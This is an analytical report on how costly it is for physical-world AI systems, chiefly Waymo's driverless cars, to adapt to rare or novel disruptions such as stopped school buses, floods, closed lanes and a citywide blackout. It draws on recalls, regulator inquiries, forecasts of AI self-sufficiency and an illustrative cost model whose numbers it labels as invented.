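# The cost of disrupting AI systems in the physical world and the cost of adapting them

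## The two costs and how to compare them

An AI system that acts in the physical world, such as a driverless car or a robot arm, learns much of its behaviour from examples, including recorded drives, labelled images and practice runs in a simulator. It may work well while the world resembles those examples. A disruption is a change, accidental or deliberate, in the surroundings or the machine itself that makes the learned behaviour fail. Adaptation is whatever restores acceptable performance, such as more training, new code or an adjustment on the spot. Engineers and forecasters disagree about how much the costs of disruption and adaptation differ, and about whether better AI will narrow the gap.

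Texas law forbids drivers to pass a school bus while it loads or unloads children. Putting a driverless car in that position costs nothing, since the bus was going to stop anyway. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, said it had finished rolling out a software fix for the problem in November 2025. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US transport safety board (NTSB), describes a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus in Austin two months later. The road safety regulator has since opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the company's cars because most of the violations came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

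Cases like this suggest that a new physical disruption generally costs little to produce and a lot to adapt to, but one case isn't enough to establish this. School buses are common, and the fix may simply have been poor.

### Rare events, new events and chosen events

A machine learning system learns from a sample of pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a camera image, and y is the right response to it. These pairs come from a probability distribution P_train, the training distribution. When the system is in use, the pairs come from a distribution P_test. Standard methods assume that P_test equals P_train, and accuracy measured in the laboratory is a guide to accuracy in use only if that assumption holds. An input is out-of-distribution when it is so unlike the training data that the system's measured accuracy is no longer a guide to how it will perform. The Stanford roboticists Sinha,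 Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that researchers have no agreed definition more precise than this.

Suppose a self-driving car has training data from dry days and wet days. A road that is still damp after rain lies between the two clusters, and the car may treat it arbitrarily as either dry or wet. A frozen road lies far outside both, so the data give the car no basis for a response. This example comes from *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* by Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years.

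A system can also fail without any shift between training and use. Sinha and colleagues note that even when P_test equals P_train, a model may do badly on rare inputs because a finite sample contains too few of them. Koopman compares this to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets, which almost certainly don't include a grand prize winner, even though the grand prize is in some sense the most important part of the distribution. Driving seems to have a heavy tail, meaning that each rare event is very unlikely but rare events together are common. Many of these events combine ordinary things. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole, but a car should stop and then drive on in the first case, and wait until the sign turns in the second.

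People in the industry tend to use "edge cases" for three kinds of events that differ in ways that affect cost. Some are rare but foreseeable, such as floods, ice and school buses, so a maker can list them and collect data on them. Others are new, and no budget for data collection covers them because nobody thought of them. An opponent chooses the third kind because the system fails on them. An input that would occur by chance once in a billion miles then occurs as often as the opponent likes.

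### Who pays for coping, and when

A maker can try to prepare a system for an event during training, or retrain it after it fails. The maker can also build a system capable of test-time adaptation, which means that it adjusts during use based on what it has just observed, without its makers retraining it. Another option is a fallback that requires no learning, such as stopping safely or asking a person. The costs of these options arise at different times and fall on different people.

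| Way of coping | When the cost falls | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the event in training | Before anything goes wrong | The maker, including for events that never happen |
| Retrain or write new code afterwards | In the weeks or months after a failure | The maker for the fix; the public for failures in the meantime |
| Test-time adaptation | In advance for the ability, then during each event | The maker for the ability; users and bystanders for early mistakes |
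| Fallback | Every time the event recurs | The operator in wages and lost service; whoever is stuck behind the stopped car |

None of these is as dependable as it looks in a table. Retraining may not work. Koopman suspects the problem is end-to-end learning, in which one large network turns sensor data into driving decisions, because engineers struggle to find the training data that will remove a specific bad behavior. Koopman admits this is speculation.

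A fallback such as stopping or calling for help only works if the car or robot detects that it is in trouble, and learned classifiers are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The fallback can also be dangerous. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that lands when its vision becomes unreliable, which is sensible unless it is above a busy road. And because a fallback doesn't adapt the system to the unfamiliar situation, the operator faces the same disruption next time.

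### A, b and G

The following method is original to this report, and its numbers are invented. Let G be the cost of producing a new kind of disruption. A kind is a group of events that one narrow fix would cover, such as all stopped school buses. Let A be the cost of an adaptation, and let b be its breadth, the number of kinds it covers. Adapting then costs A/b per kind, which we compare with G.

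Suppose an adaptation costs A = $2 million and staging a new kind of disruption costs G = $200. If the adaptation covers only the kind that prompted it, then b = 1 and A/b is 10,000 times G. If it covers 1,000 kinds, A/b falls to $2,000, which is 10 times G. A/b equals G when b = A/G, which here means the adaptation would have to cover 10,000 kinds.

So a lot depends on b. A patch that makes a car wait for the extended stop arm of a school bus has a b of 1. A car that had learned the general concept of someone telling traffic to stop would also respond correctly to a crossing guard's paddle and a police officer's raised hand, and it would ignore the paddle when it hangs upside down at the guard's side. Whether current training produces the narrow patch or the general concept is an empirical question, and it is hard to measure because deciding where one kind of event ends and another begins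 is partly a matter of judgement. It is therefore worth distinguishing a ratio of 10,000 to 1 from one of 10 to 1, but not 10 to 1 from 7 to 1.

Among other things, the comparison leaves out the harm done before the fix arrives, which can exceed A and often falls on people who never bought the product.

The comparison also leaves out a point in the maker's favour, which is that a whole fleet can share one fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026 over their behaviour at closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Every car needed the same repair. Spread across that fleet, an adaptation at the invented price of $2 million would cost about $446 a car, which is much closer to $200. But cars that share software also share its weaknesses, so a single kind of bad weather could stop hundreds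 of them on one day.

Nobody pays G when the disruption is an accident, so the ratio has no meaning, and what matters is how often the event happens and how much damage it does. If an opponent causes the disruption, G includes the cost of failed attempts to find something that works, as well as the cardboard and tape.

The gap between A/b and G may have two kinds of cause. A gap is reducible if a better learning method would shrink it. For example, if a car needs ten thousand examples of a hand-held stop sign and a learner driver needs one, most of the expense is reducible. A structural gap is one that no learning method could remove. If a camera can't detect black ice, a better network won't detect it either, and somebody has to buy another sensor. Arguments over whether AI will cope with surprises are largely about which kind of gap it faces.

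### How many surprises are left

Koopman's case for pessimism about driving rests on a short calculation. He gave an early version of the argument in a June blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), warning that a heavy tail could keep any process of driving, failing and fixing from working. He added numbers that October in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop. His example is a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and a company that tests it for a billion miles and fixes whatever it finds.

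In one version there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the company sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. In the other version there are 100,000 kinds, each turning up once in 100 billion miles. The car starts with the same failure rate in both versions, one surprise per million miles. But in the second, a billion miles of testing reveals only about 1% of the kinds, and fixing all of those raises the distance between surprises only to 1.01 million miles.

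The calculation assumes that each fix covers one kind (b = 1). Koopman doesn't vary b, but we can do so by sorting the 100,000 kinds into equal groups and letting each fix cover a whole group. With groups of 100, there are 1,000 groups, testing reveals about 63% of them, and the distance between surprises rises to about 2.7 million miles. With groups of 1,000, there are only 100 groups, and the pessimistic example becomes the optimistic one. The difference between the two examples therefore depends on how many kinds each fix covers as much as on how many kinds there are.

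The online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives a reason to expect b to stay near 1. As a system improves, the easy faults get fixed first, and the remaining ones come from interactions among many parts. With 100 subsystems and faults that need six of them to interact, the essay counts 100^6, or a trillion, places for a problem to arise, and patching one doesn't fix the others. The trillion counts every ordering separately, but there are still about 1.2 billion ways to pick six different subsystems, which is far too many to patch. A reader's comment under the essay objects that possible faults can be numerous without being likely, which I think is correct if one looks at actual failures instead of the arithmetic.

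The commenter says that real cars fail by misclassifying a woman holding a bicycle as a woman riding one. Another commenter adds that a product becomes worth having once its failure rate drops below some threshold, which may be very low but isn't zero.

Koopman accepts the point about thresholds, saying that the safety question "was never about catching them all". Companies need to catch enough of them for the public to tolerate the rest, which Koopman thinks is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Koopman also interprets the industry's use of remote human assistants as a tacit admission that training alone won't be enough.

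The best reply is the crash record. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203. Evidently, a car can have a heavy tail of unsolved cases and still drive more safely than people do on most days. But the figures don't settle how well the cars handle the tail, because 50 million miles is half the 100 million miles per critical mishap that Koopman's 2018 talk used as its yardstick. The cars also had human helpers on call, so the record is evidence for learning combined with a human fallback.

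### Unexpected work with no people on hand

The question is harder without the helpers. In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone of this kind. AI systems would reach it when they, together with the factories, mines, power plants and robots that support them, could keep running and multiplying if every human died. They would have to deal with every broken pump and blocked conveyor themselves.

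Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. The two set out their reasons in a magazine debate, Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

Lee argues that even if a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the rest. Across all the mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces, that takes far more than a few thousand people. He also thinks it is hard to predict when robots will be able to do the last 1%. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and it proved very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

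Cotra answers that AI systems could deal with the unexpected in two ways. First, companies will train them on many physical tasks, because automating those tasks is profitable. In the terms used above, this is coverage in advance. Second, the systems may become generally competent enough to take on a job they have never done, by reading the textbooks, doing it badly at first and improving by trial and error. This is test-time adaptation with a very large b. If it works, the number of possible surprises no longer matters much.

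It is a strong reply to the argument from the last 1%, but the harm from doing a job badly at first depends on the job. A bad first draft of an essay wastes a few seconds, while a bad first attempt at repairing a turbine may destroy it. If that turbine powers the data centre, the AI may not be able to try again.

Cotra's and Lee's forecasts rest on different views of robot hardware. Cotra thinks that robots lack good brains more than good hands. Lee thinks that the hands are far behind too, and he worries about durability, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't much use, however quickly it learns. Most of the gap is reducible if Cotra is right, but part of it is structural if Lee is, because better learning methods don't make motors last longer. Lee's main example, Starship's delivery robots, is weaker evidence than it seems. The robots looked ready to spread everywhere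 six years before the debate and have not, but Lee says he can't tell exactly why, and his guesses include thin profit margins. Cotra's ten-year forecast also allows for a superintelligent system that skips the humanoid stage by inventing some quite different technology, such as tiny self-replicating machines.

Cotra says she would push back her dates for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. Lee says he would bring his forward if humanoid robots became numerous, cheap and easy to repair, even with clumsy hands.

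### What evolution has that machine learning lacks

Cotra's second route requires machines that can handle situations nobody prepared them for. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) doubt that current methods will produce such machines. Their paper, *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, draws on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which can be given probabilities, and uncertainty, which can't. They argue that machine learning handles risk well but hardly addresses uncertainty.

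The paper mainly criticizes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The usual mathematics assumes that the system will be used in the same world it was trained in. It also multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, an outcome 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so a distant catastrophe counts for almost nothing. Researchers have loosened these assumptions, but according to the paper, their changes mostly leave the problem for a human to solve. Meta-learning, for instance, trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly, but someone still has to choose the range of tasks, and nothing in the method prepares the system for a task outside that range.

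Lehman and colleagues call this strategy "anticipate-and-train" and contrast it with evolution, which they call "diversify-and-filter". Evolution keeps producing varied ways of surviving, and whatever can't cope with the next surprise dies out. Organisms also create surprises for one another, so the testing never stops. The results can be very robust. Zebra mussels, for example, reached the North American Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and thrived, though nothing had specifically prepared them for those waters. A driving system trained only on American data would probably not do so well in Britain, although American tourists manage to drive there with some discomfort.

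The paper argues from examples and reports no experiment. The examples have a selection problem, because successful invaders like the zebra mussel become well known while species that died in the ballast tank go unrecorded. The paper itself mentions the trilobites, which lasted more than 200 million years and then went extinct. For evolution, A is high, since adapting takes a very long time and many organisms and lineages die in the process. A mussel arriving in Lake Erie already has the adaptations its ancestors evolved. A taxi company can't lose cars and passengers on that scale to adapt its system, although it might be able to do so in simulation.

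The other good reply is that scaling alone keeps producing models that succeed at tasks cited as evidence of their limits. Lehman and colleagues concede that the failures of current models are "a moving target". They cite ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require skills with little support in the training data and that language models had, until recently, failed to solve. Models were already making progress on ARC when the paper appeared, so it is weak evidence that models trained in the usual way can't learn unfamiliar skills. That progress is less relevant to the physical side of the argument, because a wrong answer to a puzzle causes no damage and the puzzle doesn't change while the model thinks.

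## Waymo's software fixes for school buses, flooded roads and closed lanes

A company that finds a safety defect in a vehicle on US roads has to file a public report about it, so Waymo's repairs are well documented. From December 2025 to November 2026 the company issued at least five recalls, covering stopped school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes (twice) and police hand signals. A recall of this sort is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy. The remedy is usually new software, which Waymo sends to its own cars without bringing them back to a garage.

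### How the school bus fault arose

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025 because of a news report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street on 22 September towards the right side of a school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, and the regulator thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

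Waymo explained the problem in the recall report it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. On 20 August Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do, and it deployed the release widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding the bus up and drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm.

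The cars evidently had the rule for school buses, but two parts of the software that had each worked well enough gave a bad result together. This fits the argument of *What's Hard About Long Tails?* that the faults left after the easy repairs come from interactions among parts. School buses were stopping as they always had, and Waymo's own update caused the disruption. That complicates the idea of breadth, because an adaptation that improves one behaviour can break another and so cover less than its makers think.

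Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that cars were passing buses more often. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. At two million miles a week, the cars drove about 16 million miles in that time. All 3,067 cars had the new software by the time Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

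### Whether the fix held

Austin's school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, so it could check for illegal passes (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). In a letter to Waymo on 20 November 2025, the district's lawyers counted 19 illegal passes since the school year began, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that new software was in place. In one of those five, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

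Those five don't prove that the repair failed. Waymo was still installing it until 17 November, so some of the cars may not have had it yet.

The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, more than eight hours a day including both rush hours, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who directs the regulator's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would agree, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed the recall but kept driving. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, criticised this decision in The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), arguing that Waymo only needed to stay away for about 45 minutes at each end of the school day. The longer pause the district requested would be far more expensive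 for a taxi company.

In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24, by which time the whole fleet had the software fix.

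That makes five more violations in the seven and a half weeks after the letter. If three of those weeks were school holidays, the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about seven. At that rate, five or fewer would occur by chance about 30% of the time, if violations are independent. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement", but Austin counted too few violations that winter to confirm it.

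On 6 November 2026 the regulator closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to check whether the remedy was adequate. The 2,895 cars involved are nearly three quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The regulator keeps the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

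Most of the regulator's incidents came after the fix, which is surprising given the public counts. In Austin, 19 of the 24 violations up to 12 January had already happened by 20 November. The regulator's list therefore probably includes many incidents from later months or other places. Austin may have reported so many partly because its buses have cameras, as The Verge notes, and similar incidents elsewhere could go unnoticed. Atlanta's numbers are also unclear. Claims Journal gives six violations there, but Education Week (2026) had reported nine by January, counting from May 2025. If any of the nine happened that May, before the August release, the new predictions can't have been the only cause.

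Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. This is decent evidence that its later fixes worked, at least in Austin, where cameras on every bus have been recording through the end of one school year and the start of the next. But a car can illegally pass a bus without getting a citation. The regulator counts incidents rather than citations, and it hasn't yet determined why the later incidents happened.

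### One rule, many scenes

Passing a school bus with its stop arm out is illegal in all 50 states. The rule is easy to learn, but following it takes several steps. A car has to recognise the bus, see whether its lights are flashing, work out whether the rule applies to its own lane, and predict what the bus and the children will do next. It also has to weigh the rule against other goals, such as not blocking traffic, and keep getting this right until the stop arm folds in. A mistake at any step has the same visible result, the car passing the bus, so a bystander can't tell which step failed.

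The fault in the recall report was a mistake in weighing goals, but Waymo described a detection failure in Atlanta. According to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, the company said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car hadn't detected its signals.

The violation of 12 January had yet another cause, a remote helper's mistake. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a helper in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The November fix couldn't have prevented this violation, because the car had stopped correctly before the helper answered.

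So stopped school buses, which looked like one kind of disruption, seem to be at least three.

The parking-lot session gives an idea of the scale of the problem. If scenes differ by make of bus (seven), lighting (four conditions), angle of approach (four), road layout (three) and where the children are standing (three), there are 1,008 combinations. These counts are invented, apart from the seven makes. Two cars that each make a run every two minutes would complete 240 runs in four hours. A system that generalizes well wouldn't need every combination. After training on flashing lights at dusk and on one maker's lights at noon, it should recognize that maker's lights at dusk. The violations later in December may mean that Waymo's system generalized poorly, or only that the new data hadn't yet reached the software on the road.

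Experts disagree about how much to blame the learning method. Wendy Ju, who studies how people and robots interact at Cornell Tech, told The Verge that engineers can't easily design for events they don't anticipate. That is true of many events on roads, but it's a weak defence for mishandling a stopped school bus, which every driver's handbook covers. Like Koopman, Cummings suspects end-to-end learning, and thinks Waymo has been moving towards it. Waymo says it combines end-to-end learning with separate modules. The recall report is some evidence against Cummings's view, because Waymo traced the fault to a new prediction method and an old rule about priority vehicles, which it couldn't have done with a single opaque network. However, Cummings also said the incidents had the hallmarks of a change in architecture, and the fault did appear when Waymo changed a major component.

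### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

In spring 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they could slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. The recall covered systems going back to March 2022, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, so the weakness seems to have been in the cars for up to four years. The school bus fault, by contrast, came from a single software release.

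As a first response, Waymo had set stricter weather limits on its service and updated its maps by 20 April, while NHTSA listed the permanent remedy as still under development. Carscoops' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Brain Can’t Spot A Closed Freeway* describes a car that spent close to an hour in Atlanta floodwater in May despite these limits, and reports that Waymo paused service in several cities. A weather limit only helps if somebody knows in time which streets will flood. Part of the problem may also be inherent, because the depth of floodwater is hard to judge by sight, for people as well as software. A camera captures only the surface, so the software has to estimate the depth from kerbs, parked cars and what other drivers do.

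The first recall for closed lanes, in June, covered 3,871 cars after several had driven up closed freeway ramps or into closed lanes, InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports. Waymo restricted freeway driving and promised software that would detect and avoid construction zones. The remedy was again still under development when NHTSA published its notice.

Waymo told the regulator that the cars entered these zones because they were "inappropriately prioritizing" avoiding something else. This resembles the school bus fault, in which moving out of the way took priority over staying put. If the November 2025 repair had made the cars better in general at judging when a closed road or a stop signal outranks their other goals, it might have covered closed lanes as well, but it didn't. This is only weak evidence that the repair was narrow, since the two faults may have little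 code in common, but it is what one would expect if b is close to 1.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo had resumed those rides after the first pause, so either the promised software fell short or Waymo went back before it was ready.

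Later that month, Waymo issued the recalls over closed lanes and hand signals, and Rivers reports that one of the two still had no fix. The problem with closed lanes was still unresolved five months after the first recall for it.

Unlike any repair, a freeway ban prevents every failure that could happen on a freeway, including those nobody has thought of. But it also suspends the whole freeway service for as long as it lasts.

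### A safer average with failures left in it

Waymo's overall safety record has meanwhile been very good. Fortune reports that the company found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The insurers' study, which covered fewer miles, also found that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers.

These facts are compatible because a crash rate combines every kind of crash, and the common kinds dominate the total. Suppose that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same miles and Waymo had 180. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the 180. If five such passes had each injured a child, the total would be 185, and Waymo's reduction would fall only from 82% to 81.5%. Five injured children would still be a terrible result and a fair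 reason for a city to ban the cars. Children were visible in seven of the 22 passes that Austin's cameras had recorded by mid-January, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*.

Waymo claimed in December 2025 that its repaired cars were better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That could be true. Hafezizadeh puts illegal passes by all vehicles in Austin at a little over 7,000 a year, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's 24 passes are about 0.7% of that. Its cars broke the rule less often than other vehicles only if they made up more than 0.7% of the traffic that met stopped buses, and their share isn't public.

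The district's police compare Waymo with human drivers. Assistant Chief Travis Pickford told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people ticketed for passing a bus that semester didn't get a second ticket. A ticket costs $300, so ticketing looks like a very cheap form of adaptation. The comparison is a bit unfair to Waymo, though, because most people drive one car and may seldom meet a stopped bus, while Waymo's fleet meets them all over the city. The ticketed drivers also probably knew the rule already and needed a reason to obey it, whereas Waymo's engineers had to find out what was wrong.

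Public data only partly show whether Waymo's failures have grown faster than its mileage. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so about 63% of its 270 million miles came in roughly the following year. The 82% figure mostly describes this recent, larger fleet, so growth can't have worsened the average much. Citations for passing school buses have grown more slowly than miles, if Waymo is right that they stopped in March. Whether incidents have also grown more slowly can't be determined without the regulator's confidential total. Closed-lane failures should be compared with freeway miles, which Waymo would have to publish separately.

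As Waymo's fleet grows, the weekly number of failures can rise even if the failure rate falls. Claims Journal has reported plans to expand the fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. If each car drives as much as today, every failure rate has to fall by 80% to keep the weekly number of failures level. By August 2026 Waymo was also putting cars into 15 US cities, where they kept encountering situations they weren't prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

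### What the repairs cost

Nobody staged the school buses, the rain or the roadworks, so there is no G to compare with. Estimating A and b is still worthwhile because someone who wanted to cause trouble could exploit the same faults.

Waymo doesn't publish what its repairs cost. If the November 2025 repair took 20 engineers eight weeks at $10,000 a week each, it cost $1.6 million, or about $520 for each of the 3,067 cars. This is a guess, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. It also leaves out the later work. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the company had already added some fixes for school buses to its software and was still developing others. For closed lanes, the fares lost during two freeway pauses may well exceed the cost of the engineering. The 24 tickets, at $300 each, come to $7,200, which gives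 a company this size very little reason to hurry, and much less than losing access to California's freeways does.

The November repair probably had a breadth of about 1, because it dealt with cars that moved off to avoid blocking a bus but couldn't help when a remote helper gave a wrong answer. The same release also improved other behaviour around school buses, so the breadth could be 2.

Suppose that someone deliberately stages a closed lane with ten traffic cones at $20 each, so that G is $200. If the repair for closed lanes also costs $1.6 million and covers one kind, A/b is 8,000 times G. That is close to the ratio in the earlier invented example, but it also rests on guesses, so it shows only that A/b is probably thousands of times G rather than tens.

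The most useful missing number is how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus, which Waymo could work out from its own logs. Dividing the total number of incidents by that count would give a failure rate per encounter, which anyone could track from one software release to the next.

The school bus case gives a rough minimum for how long adaptation takes. There was a written rule, a school district lent its buses, and cameras recorded the failures, but it still took about six months to get from the first known violation to the last citation. Adapting to an event that nobody anticipated should take longer on average, unless the car can work out what to do on the spot. School buses are rare but not new, so the case can't show much about how AI copes with novelty.

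The closest thing to such an event in this record happened when a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back freeway traffic. A human driver who had never seen police do this would almost certainly have stayed behind them, even without knowing why they were there. The general idea that a police car across the road means stop covers crashes, roadworks, floods and many other situations. The Waymo either lacked that idea or didn't apply it.

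## The San Francisco blackout and the capacity of human helpers

In the same winter as the school bus violations, Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut, even though their software already had the right rule for dark traffic lights. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote human helper to confirm that it was safe to go, and by early evening the helpers had fallen behind.

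### From noon to six o'clock

According to the account Waymo (2026) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services in the state, traffic lights began failing around noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for the next five hours. At about 5 pm, the number of requests for confirmation from the cars rose far above normal, and the answers slowed down. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

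Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) misreported these stops as more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to go and retrieve the rest, a little over 60 cars. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as waiting behind another vehicle, so it overstates the effect of the dark traffic signals. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company first refused to give the regulator any figure, calling it a trade secret.

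A few of the stops did much more harm than the rest. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive.

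Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The timeline mostly supports Koopman, since Waymo had about five hours to prepare while traffic signals were dark. Waymo explained that it wanted passengers to finish their trips and that the utility's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic.

### How remote assistance works

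In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo described how its cars get human help. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a shared pool, and software assigns the question to a free helper who has passed a test for that type. The helper might confirm what a camera shows or suggest a path around an obstacle, but doesn't steer, and the car can reject the advice. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and in most cases the car resolves its question before the answer arrives.

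Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Half are in the Philippines and half in Arizona and Michigan. These figures are for February 2026. Waymo hasn't published any for the night of the blackout, and it doesn't publish how often its cars request help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to give that number, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, so outsiders can't calculate how much spare capacity any of them has.

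According to Waymo's letter, a car that loses contact with the helpers can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. But according to its filing about the blackout, a car with an unanswered request waits. A complete loss of contact might therefore have blocked fewer intersections than slow answers did.

### Why the helpers ran out

The numbers in this example are invented, except for Waymo's 70 helpers. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving in one city, each car sends one request an hour, and a helper takes 30 seconds to handle each request. That makes 30,000 seconds of work an hour, which keeps about 8 helpers busy. If a blackout raises the rate to ten requests per car an hour, the same cars need about 83 helpers, more than the 70 Waymo has on duty worldwide.

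Waymo's other 2,000 cars, still sending one request an hour each, would occupy about 17 of the 70 helpers. That leaves roughly 50 for the cars in the blackout. They can answer 6,000 requests an hour, or one per car every ten minutes, but each car needs an answer every six minutes. So each car spends four minutes of every ten waiting, and at any moment about 400 cars are stopped in the road. If each car had sent five requests an hour, the same 50 people would have coped with little delay. A system like this can run well for hours and then become overloaded within minutes, which is roughly what Waymo describes.

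The real overload must have been milder or shorter than this, because the invented cars would make 6,000 long stops an hour and Waymo's made 1,593 in eleven hours. It's a bit surprising that there was an overload at all, since even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second confirmation, 70 people could have finished the roughly 58 hours of work in 50 minutes. Perhaps far fewer people were on duty, or few of them had the right certificate. The chaos on the streets may also have made each question take minutes instead of seconds, and the jams would have led to more questions.

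Bad management of the queue is another possible cause. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause spiralling delays, worse than a lack of staff would cause alone. Smith noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. If one car is waiting for an answer at the front of a lane and a second is stuck behind it, a helper who deals with the second car first wastes time, because that car still can't move. The helpers then get less done as the jam grows, unless someone treats the cars as one system and frees them in the right order.

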